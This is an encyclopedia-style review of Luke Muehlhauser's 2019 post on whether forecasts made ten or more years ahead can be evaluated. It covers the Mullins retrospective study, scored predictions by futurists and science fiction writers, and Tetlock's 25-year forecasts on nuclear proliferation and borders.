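# "How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?": Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review of forecasts made decades ahead

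## The 2019 review: its question, its method and its seven reasons for doubt

Long-range forecasting means predicting events many years ahead. Since the 1960s the United Nations, NASA, the research institute RAND and other bodies have published such forecasts, many for the year 2000, on subjects from population and energy to space technology. According to *Long-range forecasting*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the term has no generally agreed definition, but some writers use a threshold of ten years.

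Luke Muehlhauser was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, when he posted *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* on October 10, 2019. He asked how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead tend to be, and how much his foundation should rely on them. He concluded that little can be learned from the historical record, which is too poor to show whether people can forecast decades ahead.

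### Why a foundation asked

Muehlhauser joined the foundation in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He was a research analyst and then a senior research analyst, and Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser* biography lists animal consciousness, global catastrophic risks and forecasting among his topics. By the autumn of 2016 he was the main person responsible for improving the foundation's forecasts.

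The foundation had a practical interest in forecasting. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser 2016) explains that whether to make a grant depends on what will happen with the money and what would happen without it. Some of these judgments concern the next few years, such as the foundation's estimate that one criminal justice campaign had a 20% chance of success. Others look much further ahead, such as the estimate, in its case for funding work on the risks of advanced AI, that a particular sort of technology had a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

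A good deal of money depended on judgments of the second sort. The foundation recommended over $200 million of grants in 2019, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that more than half of its available capital was reasonably likely to go to improving long-term outcomes for civilization. One of its research teams was working only on whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. If forecasts over such spans are no better than guesses, grants based on them lose much of their justification.

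### From anecdotes to a track record

Most arguments about long-range forecasting that Muehlhauser had seen were anecdotal. People who believed in it listed old forecasts that now look prescient, and people who did not listed old forecasts that failed badly. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, can supply examples for both sides. It included 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reviews the ratings that a panel of experts later gave them. Among the best-rated were pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers. Among the worst were human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Selected examples like these leave out how many forecasts the authors made in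 all.

The ideal remedy would be a series of prospective experiments in which researchers collect many long-range forecasts of various kinds, made by a variety of methods, and wait to see which come true. But testing a ten-year forecast this way takes ten years.

Muehlhauser first searched for systematic evaluations of large collections of old forecasts, and found a few, all with serious limitations. He also gathered examples of past forecasting exercises to score himself, but soon judged that the results would probably not be worth the effort. Finally, he commissioned a new study from the team behind the most transparent of the existing evaluations. Carie Mullins completed it in 2018, and he found it hard to learn from as well.

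### Forecasts that nobody can mark

His first reason for doubt is imprecise wording. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can mark that right or wrong without first deciding what accuracy counts as reliable. By contrast, anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Another forecast from 1964 was that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Forecasters in 1964 also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify, or a machine that did well on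 IQ tests and could do nothing else.

A vaguely worded forecast can still be judged if all its reasonable readings turned out true, or all turned out false. But vagueness tends to be a bigger problem when the forecasting horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, is longer, because people looking decades ahead often write about technologies and measures that have no settled definition yet.

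Muehlhauser describes a partial remedy in a footnote on Open Philanthropy's original page. The forecaster writes down the imprecise forecast, perhaps with the reasoning behind it and examples of what would and would not satisfy it, and names a judge or panel to rule on it later. The forecaster then gives a probability that the judge will rule it true. For example, the vague forecast "reliable weather forecasts" would become the more precise "this named person will say in 1988 that reliable weather forecasts are in use." The forecasting site Metaculus used this method for a question on whether either of two companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Huw Price and Carl Shulman were to settle the question, and three named physicists would vote if they disagreed.

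In principle, the method can make almost any forecast precise, but Muehlhauser objects that it is often prohibitively expensive. It also changes what the forecast is about, since the forecaster has to predict the judge's psychology as well as the event, and allow for the chance that the judge will be unwilling or unable to rule. That chance is small over two years but considerable over thirty.

The second reason is that even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked if the figures are missing. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Even for this simple count, the researchers on the commissioned study found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from 15 upward. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, the sources had figures for some years but not for 2000, and it was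 also unclear what counted as a city. An agency that measures something reliably when a forecast is made may have stopped, or changed its categories, by the due date.

Gaps like these probably skew the sample as well as shrink it. The remaining forecasts will tend to be about things that governments count, such as people and power stations, and their success rate may not hold for forecasts about inventions or politics.

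### Confidence, and how to score it

The third problem is that long-range forecasters rarely say how sure they are, which matters even when a forecast is clear and the data exist. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each one a 50% chance but a bad result if they gave each one 90%. Without the stated probabilities, we can't tell which it is.

When forecasters do state probabilities, researchers look at their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Discrimination, also called resolution, is how well the probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (p − y)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and y is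 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three people forecast the same ten yes-or-no questions, and five turn out yes. Anna gives every question a 90% chance of yes. She scores 0.01 on each of the five that happen and 0.81 on each of the five that don't, an average of 0.41. Ben says 50% every time and scores 0.25. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Carla says 80% for five questions, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. She is as well calibrated as Ben but also discriminates, and she scores 0.16. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who was always certain and always wrong would score 1 (Javier Prieto, 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, a later post from the same foundation).

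This arithmetic can't be applied to forecasts that express confidence only in words. In the exercises Muehlhauser looked at, forecasters who mentioned confidence at all typically wrote "possibly" or "likely", and readers attach widely varying probabilities to such terms. He borrows an example from *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but Kennedy seems to have read the phrase as much more encouraging.

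Kahn and Wiener's book is ambiguous in the same way. They wrote that for each of their 100 innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought many of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser looked for an answer in a second list, of 25 "less likely" developments, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If the first 100 were all more likely than these, each must have had a probability above 83%. Muehlhauser was inclined to accept this reading, which would make Kahn and Wiener hugely overconfident, since the panel judged only about 45% of the 100 forecasts accurate.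 The inference is reasonable, but it takes several steps because Kahn and Wiener did not state the probability themselves.

### Difficulty, incentives and causes

The fourth reason for doubt is that a good score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Anyone can be right by forecasting that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years, and anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to heads on a fair coin. Similarly, people who forecast sports or the weather may have better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters, yet not be better forecasters.

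One way to measure difficulty is with a baseline, a simple method applied to the same questions, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line or polling educated people at the time. A 1967 poll of experts on the same 100 innovations could have been the baseline for *The Year 2000*, but Muehlhauser had no such poll. Another way is with a null model, the score that random guessing would get. Tetlock built one into his early tournaments on political questions by fixing the possible answers in advance. If a country's borders can stay the same, expand or contract, a random guess has a one in three chance of being right. A prediction like the one about reliable weather forecasts has no such list, so the chance of getting it right by luck is unclear. Muehlhauser did not find the null models in the existing evaluations convincing, including the one in the study he commissioned.

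Statisticians have proposed ways round the problem. One, item response theory, estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, so that people who answered different questions can be compared. Muehlhauser mentions it in the footnotes but had not evaluated it in detail.

The fifth reason is that forecasters often had little to gain from being right. Many exercises had no concrete plan to check the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises, or paid by the same funders, ever checked them. Few exercises were tournaments, in which several people or methods compete on the same questions.

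Some studies that did plan a check chose a scoring method that failed to reward honesty. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Kartik Waghmare and Johanna Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Say a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Her expected penalty for stating p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest, at 0.21, when p = 0.7. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. If the penalty is the gap itself, not its square, she can expect 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she does best by exaggerating.

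Weak incentives also make failure hard to interpret. If past forecasters expected nobody to check their reports, they may have been wrong because accuracy didn't matter to them, and might have foreseen more with effort.

Sixth, very few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others. If forecasts made by extending trends beat those made by panels of experts, the method may be better, or its users may have chosen subjects with long, smooth data series, where any method would have done well. Random assignment settles such questions. In one set of short-range tournaments, for instance, the organizers gave randomly chosen participants up to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and their forecasts improved noticeably. Muehlhauser had called this result especially compelling in 2016. He knew of hardly any long-range work with a comparable design.

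### Whether the lessons would transfer

The last reason is that Muehlhauser was unsure how much of Tetlock's work would carry over to the foundation's own forecasts. That work came closest to escaping the other six problems, though it was mostly not long-range. Some differences favored Muehlhauser's colleagues, many of whom had spent hours on calibration training and knew that it is often best to start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period. But they wrote their forecasts quickly while filling in an internal template, and they rarely had clear base rates to hand. Their wording was often vague, because the things that mattered most to a grant were impossible to state exactly or would have taken too much effort. Some grants depended on stable trends continuing, which may be easier to foresee than elections, while others depended on events that had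 never happened before. It is hard to say whether these differences help or hurt the foundation's forecasts overall.

Muehlhauser wanted a study of a large and "somewhat varied" collection of long-range forecasts, which excluded work confined to variables with plentiful historical data or to a narrow field such as a handful of economic indicators. He had found none that also avoided the other problems, and he asked readers to tell him if they knew of one. His conclusion that the record teaches little therefore applies to forecasts in general, and the record for some well-measured quantity might still be informative.

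He concluded that "it is difficult to learn much of value from those exercises", either about whether long-range forecasting is feasible or about how best to do it. The foundation would keep making numerical long-range forecasts so that it might eventually learn something "at least for our own case". According to Prieto, a grant investigator can enter a probability, a prediction and a date in the write-up, and later marks the prediction true or false. In an internal document, Muehlhauser gave reasons for this practice that apply whether or not long-range forecasting is feasible. Checking forecasts may help people get better at making them. A number is clearer to a colleague than "seems likely", which could mean 55% or 90%. Writing a forecast down also preserves what the investigator expected of a grantee before the results came in. Where nobody can measure what a grant achieved, the foundation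 can at least see whether its predictions were right. As of October 2016, the foundation had only recently begun attaching probabilities to its grants, so its earliest ten-year forecasts would not come due until about 2026.

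## Old forecasts scored after the fact

Until more forecasts like the foundation's come due, most of the evidence comes from retrospective evaluations, in which researchers collect old forecasts and judge whether they came true. Richard Albright (2002) did this for *The Year 2000*. He asked eight experts to rate each of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that seemed absurd. Muehlhauser explains that an innovation counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the innovations were judged accurate overall, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications.

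The cut-off was stricter than it looks. A 2 meant the innovation had arrived, and a 3 meant it had not happened yet. If seven experts gave a 2 and the eighth gave a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. The experts also disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had arrived.

Even so, on Muehlhauser's reading of their book, Kahn and Wiener were much more overconfident than untrained people answering general knowledge questions. He cites a review of calibration studies in which such people were right 70% to 80% of the time when they said they were 90% sure.

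Two later evaluations covered only technology forecasts. The study by Fye and colleagues (2013) grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones, and those based on quantitative information were more accurate than the rest. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) evaluated forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall. Muehlhauser thought both studies had many of the limitations he listed in 2019.

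### The commissioned study

Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) extended the Defense Department work to population, economics, energy and the environment, and included only forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser chose its 17 source documents, published between 1964 and 2000. He wanted authors who were trying to say what was likely, and preferred those who had done substantial analysis for a serious audience, such as a government agency. The results may therefore not hold for casual predictions.

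One of the 17 documents only cited other people's forecasts. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from the remaining 16 and determined the outcomes of 435. They counted 152 of those 435 (35%) as successes.

For a forecast to succeed, the event had to happen near the predicted date. The margin on either side was 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so for a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the event could happen any time from 1997 to 2003. When forecasters had given a range of years, the team used that range.

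This rule works for inventions but gives odd results for quantities. A forecast made in 1978 put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 in work at 55.2% in 1990. The rule allowed an error of 30% of the 12 years, or 3.6 years, so the window ran from 1986 to 1994 after rounding. The share reached 55% in 1985, so the forecast failed by a year. Judged by the actual 1990 figure of 58.5%, though, the forecast was about three points too low. The same table put Sweden at 85.8%. That forecast also failed, because the Swedish rate peaked around 1990 about 2% short of it. Of twelve countries' forecasts from the table, only the one for the United Kingdom counted as a success.

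Muehlhauser made this objection himself in a note on the Open Philanthropy page. Mullins had treated every item as a timing forecast, meaning a forecast that an event will first happen in about a given year, but many were not. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The team marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Other items were forecasts that something would not happen, such as fusion power becoming a significant source of energy by 2000, or forecasts of a growth rate over a whole period. Many of these received an error of zero years, although they did not predict when an event would happen.

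The team also had to turn verbal forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts. They took "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" to mean a probability above 60%, and scored statements using these words as forecasts that the event would occur. They dropped statements containing "may" or "could". A forecaster who meant 65% by "likely" would expect about a third of such forecasts to fail, so the 35% success rate doesn't measure how overconfident these forecasters were.

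### Which methods did better

Mullins compared seven ways of producing forecasts.

| Method | Success rate | Successes among verified forecasts | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several methods combined | 100% | 7 of 7 | 1 |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 48% | 38 of 80 | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 41% | 15 of 37 | 1 |
| Models | 38% | 41 of 109 | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 30% | 40 of 133 | 4 |
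| Expert sourcing | 16% | 10 of 61 | 1 |
| Source analysis | 13% | 1 of 8 | 1 |

The gap between quantitative trends and expert sourcing is too large to be luck if each forecast counts as separate evidence. But the forecasts came in batches from a few documents, so a method's score depends heavily on which documents used it. Among the documents that used quantitative trends, forecasts succeeded 68% of the time in a NASA study of space technology, 43% in a UN study of urban and rural population, and 20% in a UN study of agriculture.

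The experts' poor result rests almost entirely on Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study, which supplied 60 of the 61 expert-sourced forecasts. The forecasts about reliable weather forecasts and high-IQ machines also came from this study. Its wording caused problems throughout. For example, one forecast was that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka had fitted that description since 1942. The study's forecasts also covered unusually long periods. Almost a quarter of the expert-sourced forecasts had horizons of more than 35 years, and all of those failed. The experts' 16% result may therefore reflect the questions they were asked in 1964 more than any general weakness of asking experts.

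### Better than guessing?

Mullins's main finding was that all seven methods beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test could not have shown this, because it assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing and would reject that assumption only if the method's success rate was improbably low. After the team removed 12 outliers, expert sourcing succeeded 17% of the time and source analysis 13%. Both rates are below 21%, but neither was low enough for the test to reject the assumption, so Mullins counted both methods as better than guessing.

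Most of the other methods beat guessing by a statistically significant margin, if 21% is the right success rate for guesses. Scenarios had the lowest success rate of these methods, at 31% with outliers removed, and guesses with a 21% chance of success would do that well less than 1% of the time. This calculation again treats every forecast as independent.

The 21% comes from a null model, described in an appendix, in which each event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. That span is the length of the longest forecast (36 years) plus the largest dating error left after outliers were removed (23 years). For a forecast made t years ahead, the window for success is 1 + 0.6t years wide, so the chance of succeeding by luck is (1 + 0.6t)/59. Averaging this over every forecast length from 1 to 36 years gives 21%.

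However, none of the forecasts was shorter than ten years. Averaging from 10 to 36 years gives a guessing rate of 25%, which is enough to change the verdict on the experts. The main text gives their result a p-value of 0.30, meaning guessing would do that badly 30% of the time. A table in the appendix gives 0.04, which by the usual standard would mean that the experts did worse than guessing. The table lists nine successes where the main text has ten, and its p-value fits a guessing rate of about 25%, although the table is labeled 21%.

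The 59-year period is just as questionable. A period of 40 years would put the guessing rate at 30%, and a period of 100 years would put it at 12%. The null model also assumes that every event happens at some point, but 187 of the 423 forecasts had no recorded date of fulfillment. No guessed date could be right for an event that never happened, which suggests that 21% is too high. Because some of these errors could raise the estimate and others lower it, nobody can tell from this study what guessing would have scored.

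### Did accuracy fall with distance?

Forecasts succeeded 34% of the time at a horizon of 10 years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another, which would be good news for long-range forecasting.

But the allowed error grew with the forecast's horizon. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, and a thirty-year forecast to within nine. By the study's formula, guessing would succeed 12% of the time at 10 years, 22% at 20 and 32% at 30. The ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as chance, while those of about 30 years did hardly better. The formula has the faults already described, and the subjects of the forecasts also varied with the horizon. Still, equal success rates under a widening margin suggest that longer-range forecasts missed by more years. Among events that did happen,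 forecasts with the shortest horizons missed by about three years less than those with the longest, though this difference could be due to chance.

Mullins also reported that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. This finding rests on 236 forecasts and leaves out the 187 with no event date, because only events that have happened can have a dating error. Some of those left out were the most overoptimistic of all, such as NASA's 1975 forecast that large crews in space would have fully recycling life support by 2000. The study therefore can't rule out a general tendency to expect things too soon.

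Muehlhauser advised against drawing "major substantive conclusions" from the study. He thought the forecasts might be useful to someone who judged them by other methods. Mullins published them all, with the evidence used to score each one. Anyone who reuses the data will need to clean it first. For example, the same UN forecast of infant mortality appears twice, listed as fulfilled in 1992 in one entry and in 1991 in the other.

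### Science fiction writers and futurists

In June 2022, Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* took a more favorable view of the historical record. He had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common reply was that people are bad at predicting the distant future. To test this, he picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, because they had thought about technology but had not become famous by being right.

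Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research scored the predictions in about eight weeks. They searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and ignored the fiction. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead, and "hard" means a difficulty of 4 or 5.

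| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous | Success rate if those count as misses | Hard predictions correct, without the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in preparation. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Clarke was solid but harder to judge. He thought Heinlein was bad, since many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. He called the three "mediocre" but far from hopeless.

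He distinguished between being overconfident and having no foresight. Kahn and Wiener were right about 45% of the time, and Karnofsky saw success rates of 40% to 50% on interesting predictions as a recurring pattern. Forecasters with such a rate look foolish if they claimed near certainty, but they may still have had some ability to foresee things that were not obvious.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in September 2022. Luu scored predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, taking each prediction as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most predictions by others, including Alvin Toffler, were too vague to score. Luu blamed a shallow grasp of the subjects and a habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything.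 People with deep knowledge of their field did better, but their results are weak evidence about long-range forecasting, because Luu had picked them from memory for their seemingly good records and many of their predictions were for less than ten years ahead.

Kurzweil is the only person both Karnofsky and Luu discuss. Karnofsky relied on two earlier assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. For the predictions about 2009, ratings of true or weakly true were about as common as ratings of false or weakly false. For those about 2019, false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objected that the 2019 figures pooled every rater's votes, even though raters had chosen which predictions to skip. By the pooled figures, 12% of the predictions were true. When the ratings are averaged for each prediction instead, only 3 of 105 predictions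 are closer to true than to weakly true.

In *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, another reader tried several ways of combining the ratings. Six predictions had a median rating of true, and 14 had true as their most common rating. The reader accepted much of Luu's criticism of the method but disputed that anything short of true should count as false. If a 1960 prediction says an unlikely event will happen in 2010 and it happens in 2011, the prediction is wrong in a very different way from one made for 1965 that still has not come true. The raters disagreed about a prediction on cochlear implants, probably because Kurzweil had not said what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

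Luu made similar complaints about Arb's scoring. Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages, while Luu counted them as misses. Arb also marked as correct some statements that Luu would not have scored at all, such as one that something "may well" happen. These choices explain part of the gap between the two sets of scores, but probably not most of it. If every ambiguous case is counted as a miss, the three novelists still score between 28% and 40%, and Luu accepted that they did significantly better than the futurists.

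Karnofsky and Luu disagree about how much credit such scores deserve. Karnofsky gave credit for hits that seemed hard to foresee, even among many misses. Luu replied that a forecaster deserves no credit for bold predictions if only the dull ones come true, and judged that Kurzweil's hits were mostly dull, such as the prediction that no giant economic collapse would stop growth. Settling this would require knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time. Arb tried to estimate this with its difficulty ratings, but the raters already knew the outcomes. Karnofsky conceded that he had no quantitative benchmark for a good score and was relying on his own judgment of how hard the predictions were.

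## Probability forecasts recorded in advance and scored when due

A forecast is easier to judge if the forecaster gave a probability at the time and other people answered the same question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts in Expert Political Judgment, a project that ran from 1987 to 2003.

In the first project, each expert forecast events in four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. For instance, they might give probabilities that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Some questions were about events 10 or 25 years ahead. But when Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. His "long-term" forecasts were therefore mostly for three to five years ahead, and his "short-term" ones for one or two.

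### Do experts fall to chance after five years?

Tetlock and Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* that the accuracy of these experts "declined toward chance five years out", and others have repeated the claim. Muehlhauser checked it against the scores in Tetlock's 2005 book and found a smaller drop than he had expected. He gives the figures in a footnote on the Open Philanthropy page.

| Forecasts | Calibration score (lower is better) | Discrimination score (higher is better) |
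|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | .023 | .027 |
| Experts, long-term | .026 | .021 |
| Non-experts, short-term | .024 | .023 |
| Non-experts, long-term | .020 | .021 |

The calibration score is a squared gap, so a score of .023 means that the experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average, and .026 means about 16. By Tetlock's conversion, the discrimination scores mean that the experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in short-term outcomes and about 13% in long-term ones, compared with none for guessing.

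So the experts' accuracy moved toward chance, but they kept more than three-quarters of their discrimination, which was low to begin with. Extending each country's past trend did better than any of the human groups, as Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Since so few of the longer forecasts had come due, we can learn almost nothing from the scores about accuracy at ten years or more.

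### A curve that stops after a year

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project had many more forecasters but much shorter horizons, mostly one to six months. It competed in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers to answer hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Each year they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. About 70% of the superforecasters kept that status the following year, so their success was not mostly luck.

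Muehlhauser reproduced a graph from one of the project's unpublished reports that plots accuracy against the number of days before a question closed. Accuracy is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. About 375 days ahead, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as guessing. Superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with their accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer horizons, though he accepted that nobody could know.

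Readers of the review were doubtful. One, who had traded on prediction markets for years, pointed out that the slope depends on the questions. Questions about whether the Sun would still exist would produce a high, flat line, and questions about coin flips would produce a low, flat one. Kokotajlo writes that the tournament's organizers had looked for questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%, which excludes most things stable enough to foresee easily.

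Another reader noticed that questions asking whether something will happen by a given date get easier as the date approaches. Suppose an earthquake has a 0.2% chance of striking a region on any given day. The chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − 0.998³⁶⁵, or about 52%. If eleven months pass without one, the chance for the remaining 30 days is only about 6%. The forecaster can now be much more confident, but is no better at predicting earthquakes. This effect may explain part of ordinary forecasters' rise from chance to near-perfect accuracy. If so, the curve exaggerates how quickly forecasting skill declines over longer horizons.

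### The 25-year forecasts come due

Muehlhauser noted in 2019 that most of the 25-year forecasts from *Expert Political Judgment* would come due by 2022. He encouraged Tetlock to score them, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In the acknowledgements, they thank Muehlhauser as someone "without whom this article might never have been written".

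These forecasts had been a sideline, because few people expected to find any skill 25 years out. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four of the 13 and 11 of the 34 counted as proliferation experts, because they said they had worked or published on the subject. Nine of the 34 counted as experts on borders. Everyone spent only about a minute on each country.

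India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock had asked both groups about Pakistan and North Korea but only the first about India, so the answer was yes to five of the 42 questions, or 12%. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, or 23%. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Proliferation, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
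|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | .02 | .03 | .05 | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Non-experts | .03 | .06 | .08 | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Base rate | .02 | .09 | .10 | .09 | .11 | .17 |
| No change | .02 | .10 | .12 | .10 | .13 | .23 |

The base-rate row shows the score for someone who knew in advance what share of the events would happen but not which ones. This is a demanding baseline, because nobody knew that share in 1988 or 1997. Experts and non-experts beat it on both subjects, at both 10 and 25 years.

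Every score gets worse at longer ranges, partly because more events have time to happen, and comparing the forecasters with the base rate allows for this. The forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank with time on both topics. On the rounded scores, the proliferation experts' penalty was about two-thirds lower than the base rate's at ten years and one-half lower at 25. On borders, both groups' penalties were about a third lower than the base rate's at ten years but only about an eighth lower at 25.

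The proliferation experts outscored non-experts mainly by discriminating better. They gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, gives the averages for individual countries. Experts put India at 75%, North Korea at 72% and Pakistan at 71%, well above Iran at 52% and Iraq at 37%. Non-experts ranked the same three countries highest, but at 51% to 54%, barely above Iraq at 49%. Experts' AUC was 0.97 at 25 years, against 0.89 for non-experts. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25.

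These differences rest on very few events. To test whether the experts' lead was due to chance, Tetlock and colleagues compared the groups over 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon. Only ten of those had a positive outcome, and all ten came from the decisions of three countries. The test treats each combination as separate evidence, so it makes the experts' lead look more certain than it is.

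Scores can also depend on events that nearly happened. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and non-experts put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no such attack happened, but they would have scored worse if one had. Tetlock and colleagues also tried changing other outcomes. The experts still scored better when Iran counted as a nuclear power, and when Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya did.

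The forecasters also seem to have raised their probabilities too little as the horizon lengthened. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years gave it a lower chance over longer periods than this formula implies, though the risk need not be constant. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

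### Why expertise helped only once

Commentators offered several explanations for why experts did better than non-experts on proliferation but not on borders. Daniel Treisman proposed that expertise helps when a process is regular enough for specialists to learn but not so regular that everyone can predict it. Building a bomb requires certain known steps, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), suggested that non-experts overestimate how easy it is to develop a nuclear weapon. Etel Solingen thought non-experts might have assumed that any threatened country would want one. The country averages partly support these explanations, since non-experts gave higher probabilities than experts to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, though not to Iran or Germany.

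All of these explanations came after the results were known. Researchers could at least test Treisman's on other subjects, if they classified the subjects by regularity before seeing anyone's scores.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that the study's samples were small, its measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%. Anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. Most importantly, they had picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They attributed whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

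The aim was to see whether there is any political subject on which people can forecast 25 years ahead, so it made sense to start with promising ones. The study is good evidence that such forecasting is sometimes possible, but because the subjects were selected this way, it can't show how often.

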